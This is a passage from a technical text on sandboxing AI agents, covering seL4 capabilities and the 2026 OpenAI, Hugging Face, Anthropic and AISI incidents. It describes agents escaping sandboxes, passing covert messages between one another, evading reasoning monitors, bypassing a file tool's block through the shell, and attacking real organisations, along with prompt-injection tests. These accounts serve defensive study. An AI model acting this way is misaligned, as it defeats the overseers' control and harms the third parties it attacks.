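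On a small kernel such as seL4, each program, including each driver and file system, can run in a compartment that starts with no rights. Designers then give the compartment capabilities, the unforgeable references described earlier, for the things the program may use.

| Sandbox | Software that has to work |
|---|---|
| Process | The operating system's kernel, every program with administrator rights, and the user's permission settings |
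| Container | The same kernel, the program that sets up containers, and each container's settings |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the simulated devices, and usually an operating system on the host that manages them |
| Small kernel | The kernel, the code that starts the system, the list of who holds which capability, and any driver or service the program depends on |

All four also depend on the hardware. seL4 has far fewer lines of code than Linux, but that comparison covers only the first item in the last row.

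On 19 July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI escaped from a container through a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel it shared with the host machine, and they gained full control of that machine. OpenAI then required all work in that research environment to run in small virtual machines.

Some guards for AI agents run in the same process as the agents they govern. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works this way. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't provide isolation at the operating system level. Malicious code that gets into the shared process may therefore be able to reach the guard's memory.

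### Every opening adds something to trust

A sandbox with no openings would be easy to trust, but nobody could give it work or read the results. A coding agent needs a connection to its model, which often runs on another company's servers. It also needs files to edit and software packages to install, and many tasks require web pages, email or a database.

Each opening in a sandbox leads to a service that handles requests written by the agent. The service usually has rights that the agent lacks, which is why the agent needs it. If a flaw in the service lets the agent use those rights, the sandbox's walls don't prevent it. The service is therefore part of the trusted computing base, even if the designers thought of it as a convenience.

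Suppose the walls of a sandbox have a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that an agent could exploit, and a service behind one opening has a 1 in 100 chance. The chance that at least one of them is flawed is then between 1% and 1.01%, whether or not the flaws are independent, so perfect walls would lower the risk by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. With ten such services whose flaws are independent, the chance rises to about 9.6%. Assessors estimating the probability that a sandbox is imperfect need this combined chance, which covers the walls and every service behind an opening.

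### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. An agent taking the test must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and relied on the sandbox to contain the models.

The agents worked in containers, and separate controls governed their network access. In its first statement about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing packages through an internal service. The service was Artifactory, a commercial product that stores copies of public software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had its own internet access so that it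 could download the packages.

This design was reasonable because it replaced direct connections to many outside sites with one route that OpenAI controlled. But the agents only needed to fetch packages, and the product behind that route also accepted uploads, managed user accounts and ran plug-ins. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the product.

There had been signs of trouble for weeks, according to OpenAI's technical report.

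| Date | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages in the package service and reaching the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of the July response did not learn how much it mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
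| 4–5 July | The service failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, withdrew credentials and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service | Nothing until an alert on 19 July |

The messages were a covert channel, like the clerk's folder requests in Rushby's imaginary office. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, but they could all write to the same service. After the rebuild wiped their first messages, they put new ones in folder names.

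On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package service, a permitted route that the block did not cover.

Some agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, using flaws in the company's software and login credentials they had found on the public internet. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

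Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Its staff first tried to use commercial AI models to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safety filters blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used an openly available model on their own computers.

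OpenAI's alert about unusual use of the package service's credentials came eleven days after its agents had regained internet access. The next day, investigators connected the two cases when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. They stopped ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages.

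### Why the agents looked for a way out

The incident offers some evidence about what affects *q*, the probability in the earlier risk formula that an agent looks for a way round its guard. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Agents with an impossible task and plenty of time seem to have been the most likely to search.

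Changes outside the sandbox can also make attacks less likely. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack the test infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that its customers use. An estimate of *q* from ordinary use could therefore be a hundred times too low for a test with different instructions.

OpenAI's changes cover both the sandbox itself and the services that agents can reach from it. It removed the package service from that research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control, and is adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. It is also adding decoys as tripwires and building a way to halt every test of a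 given kind at once.

OpenAI expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next one.

### Tests that were online by mistake

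After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, so no model had to get past any barrier to reach the internet.

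In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the sixth, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed.

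Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models reasonably believed that everything was simulated. After a closer look, it concluded instead that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and had acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been offline as intended.

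Anthropic also checked whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The monitors would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. This is a good reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimate for its own monitors.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular that had the same kind of fault. It also described a different case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but did not specify what they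 were allowed to do on the internet. Monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

| Tests | Route to the internet | What let the agents cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Only through the package service | Unknown flaws in the service |
| Irregular's | None intended, but the connection was open | A wrong setting that nobody had checked |
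| AISI's | Open on purpose | Only the instructions limited how agents used it |

A smaller or better-verified kernel would not have prevented any of the Irregular or AISI incidents. In Irregular's tests, a short program that tried to contact an outside address from inside each sandbox could have exposed the mistake in seconds. Operators would have to run it before every test, because someone can change a setting at any time. The check would have been less useful at OpenAI, where a direct connection really was blocked.

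### Access checks inside single tools

Most people who use coding agents rely on the checks that come with the product rather than on anything as elaborate as OpenAI's test environment. *Ring-0 by Default* used the same setup as its experiments on stopping tasks to test where three products enforce these checks. It found that the checks often apply to one tool rather than to the whole agent.

Gemini CLI's file tool, for example, blocks writes outside the project folder, even in the product's most permissive mode. But the agent can also run shell commands, which in that mode can write outside the folder. The researchers asked a real model to write such a file five times. It succeeded through the shell every time, and in four of the five runs it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. The model had a task to finish and another tool that worked, and nothing suggests that it was hostile.

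The same gap appeared in network access. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which computer they are contacting, but a shell command in any of the three products could reach an internal computer without that check. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent made the connection in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, though no barrier prevented it. Subagents don't narrow the gap either, since in all 45 runs a subagent could write outside the folder exactly when its parent could.

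This is a failure of complete mediation. The file tool's check may be short, correct and easy to test, and its record of refusals would look reassuring, but it controls only one of the routes to the file. In its two stricter modes, Codex CLI uses a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforces. The kernel is a better place for the check because both tools and shell commands have to go through it to access files.

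Like the tests of stopping tasks, these experiments covered only particular versions of the products. They show whether a barrier exists but don't measure how often an attacker would get past it.

*Kairos* moves the check to the edge of a virtual machine. A tool call, a shell command and a script that the agent wrote all reach that edge as the same few kinds of file and network operation, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish between them. This adds about two milliseconds to each operation.

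A sandbox that covers every route still needs a way to determine which operations to allow. Suppose an agent is setting up a project, and an online guide includes a step to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Legitimate guides often include the same step. *Kairos* lets the agent continue with a copy of the files and postpones the decision. If the script later tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the transfer and discards the script.

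This cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks used to test CaMeL, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A stricter version, which refused anything that the written rules couldn't approve, was no safer and completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks. The first version completed more because a language model judges the doubtful cases. Much of the system's usefulness therefore depends on a component that nobody can verify, even though a fixed boundary provides the confinement. The designers accept this and let the model decide only what the rules leave open.

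### AI agents on seL4

Alhindi took the opposite approach and tried to give the agent as few rights as possible. Each agent and each tool has its own compartment on seL4. An agent can call a tool only if it holds a capability for a channel to that tool. Designers can also split a tool into several functions, each with its own channel.

Alhindi's example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The email agent can read the inbox but has no channel to the bank, so it can't obey an email that tells it to send money. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can pay anyone alone. Whenever an agent calls the bank, the kernel attaches a number that identifies the caller. The agent can't change this number, so it can't approve a payment in another agent's name.

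The designer fixes all these permissions before the system starts, so it is possible to check the team in advance. Alhindi used a rule of thumb from Meta that no agent should be able to do all three of these things: read text from strangers, see private data and take actions with lasting effects. Each of the five agents individually follows the rule, but they pass text to one another. Alhindi traced where that text could go and found that four of the five could take such actions while both strangers' text and private data could reach them.

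In a trial, Alhindi put a malicious instruction in a supplier's email and ran the team 40 times. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the supplier's bank details. Every message used a permitted channel, so the kernel did not block any of them.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that extracts four items from each invoice and ignores the rest. In 40 more runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent. Simplicity helps here because the narrow interface keeps a stranger's words from reaching the agents. This works only because the team needs nothing else from the email. It would not work for an agent that summarises customer complaints, which has to read what the customer wrote.

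The design also shows how much can surround a small kernel. The team takes up 22 compartments, and all except the five that contain agents include some trusted code. Those 17 hold the tools, a supervisor that can stop an agent, drivers, and network software. The automatically generated report on who holds which capability is 60,207 lines long, about six times the length of the kernel. Few people would read it, though a program can check it.

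### What the kernel stopped

For a larger test, Alhindi used the banking and workplace-chat parts of AgentDojo. They contain 249 cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent will read. Alhindi ran each case three times in each of three arrangements, for a total of 747 runs per arrangement.

| Where the agent ran | Functions it could call | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
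|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | All | 52% | 46% |
| seL4 | All | 48% | 46% |
| seL4 | Only those the task needed | 7% | 43% |

Moving the agent to seL4 made almost no difference until Alhindi also limited its permissions. The agent then tried 2,095 times to call functions it didn't have, and the kernel refused every call. But none of these attacks targeted the kernel, so Linux would probably have done as well if it had enforced the same permissions. The test is good evidence for giving agents few permissions, but it doesn't show how much is gained by enforcing them with a small, verified kernel. Such a kernel should matter most against an agent that looks for kernel flaws.

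The limits may have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, it completed 58% of tasks with the limits and 68% when it could call everything. Alhindi reports that the difference is not statistically significant, but a test with only 37 such tasks could easily miss a real loss of that size.

The 7% figure also depends on the model sometimes ignoring the attacker. To remove that factor, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that did everything the attacker wanted. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With limited permissions, the kernel stopped 181 of those and 67 got through, or 27%. The 27% figure is more relevant for an agent that might be working against its owner.

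Every attack that got through used only functions the agent needed for its real task. In about half of the successful attacks on the model, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, so the agent had permission to send money, and it sent money to the attacker. A capability lets an agent use the payment function but doesn't limit who gets paid. Rules about recipients, like those described for output filters, could stop some of these attacks.

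Several of the study's choices make the result look better than it would in an ordinary deployment. Alhindi took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's own model solution, so the agent had exactly the functions the task required. A company that sets permissions before it knows what users will ask for would have to grant more. Alhindi tested only GPT-4o mini, which is now old, and a newer model might follow more or fewer of the planted instructions. Alhindi also ran a debugging version of seL4 on a simulated processor, a configuration the kernel's proofs don't cover. The program that connected the agents to their model ran outside seL4.

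The same limits would have only partly protected OpenAI in July. Its agents needed packages, so on seL4 they would have held a capability for the package service, and the kernel would have passed on their requests. If they had been granted only the function that fetches a named package, they would have lost access to uploads, accounts and plug-ins, but they could still have reached a flaw in that function.
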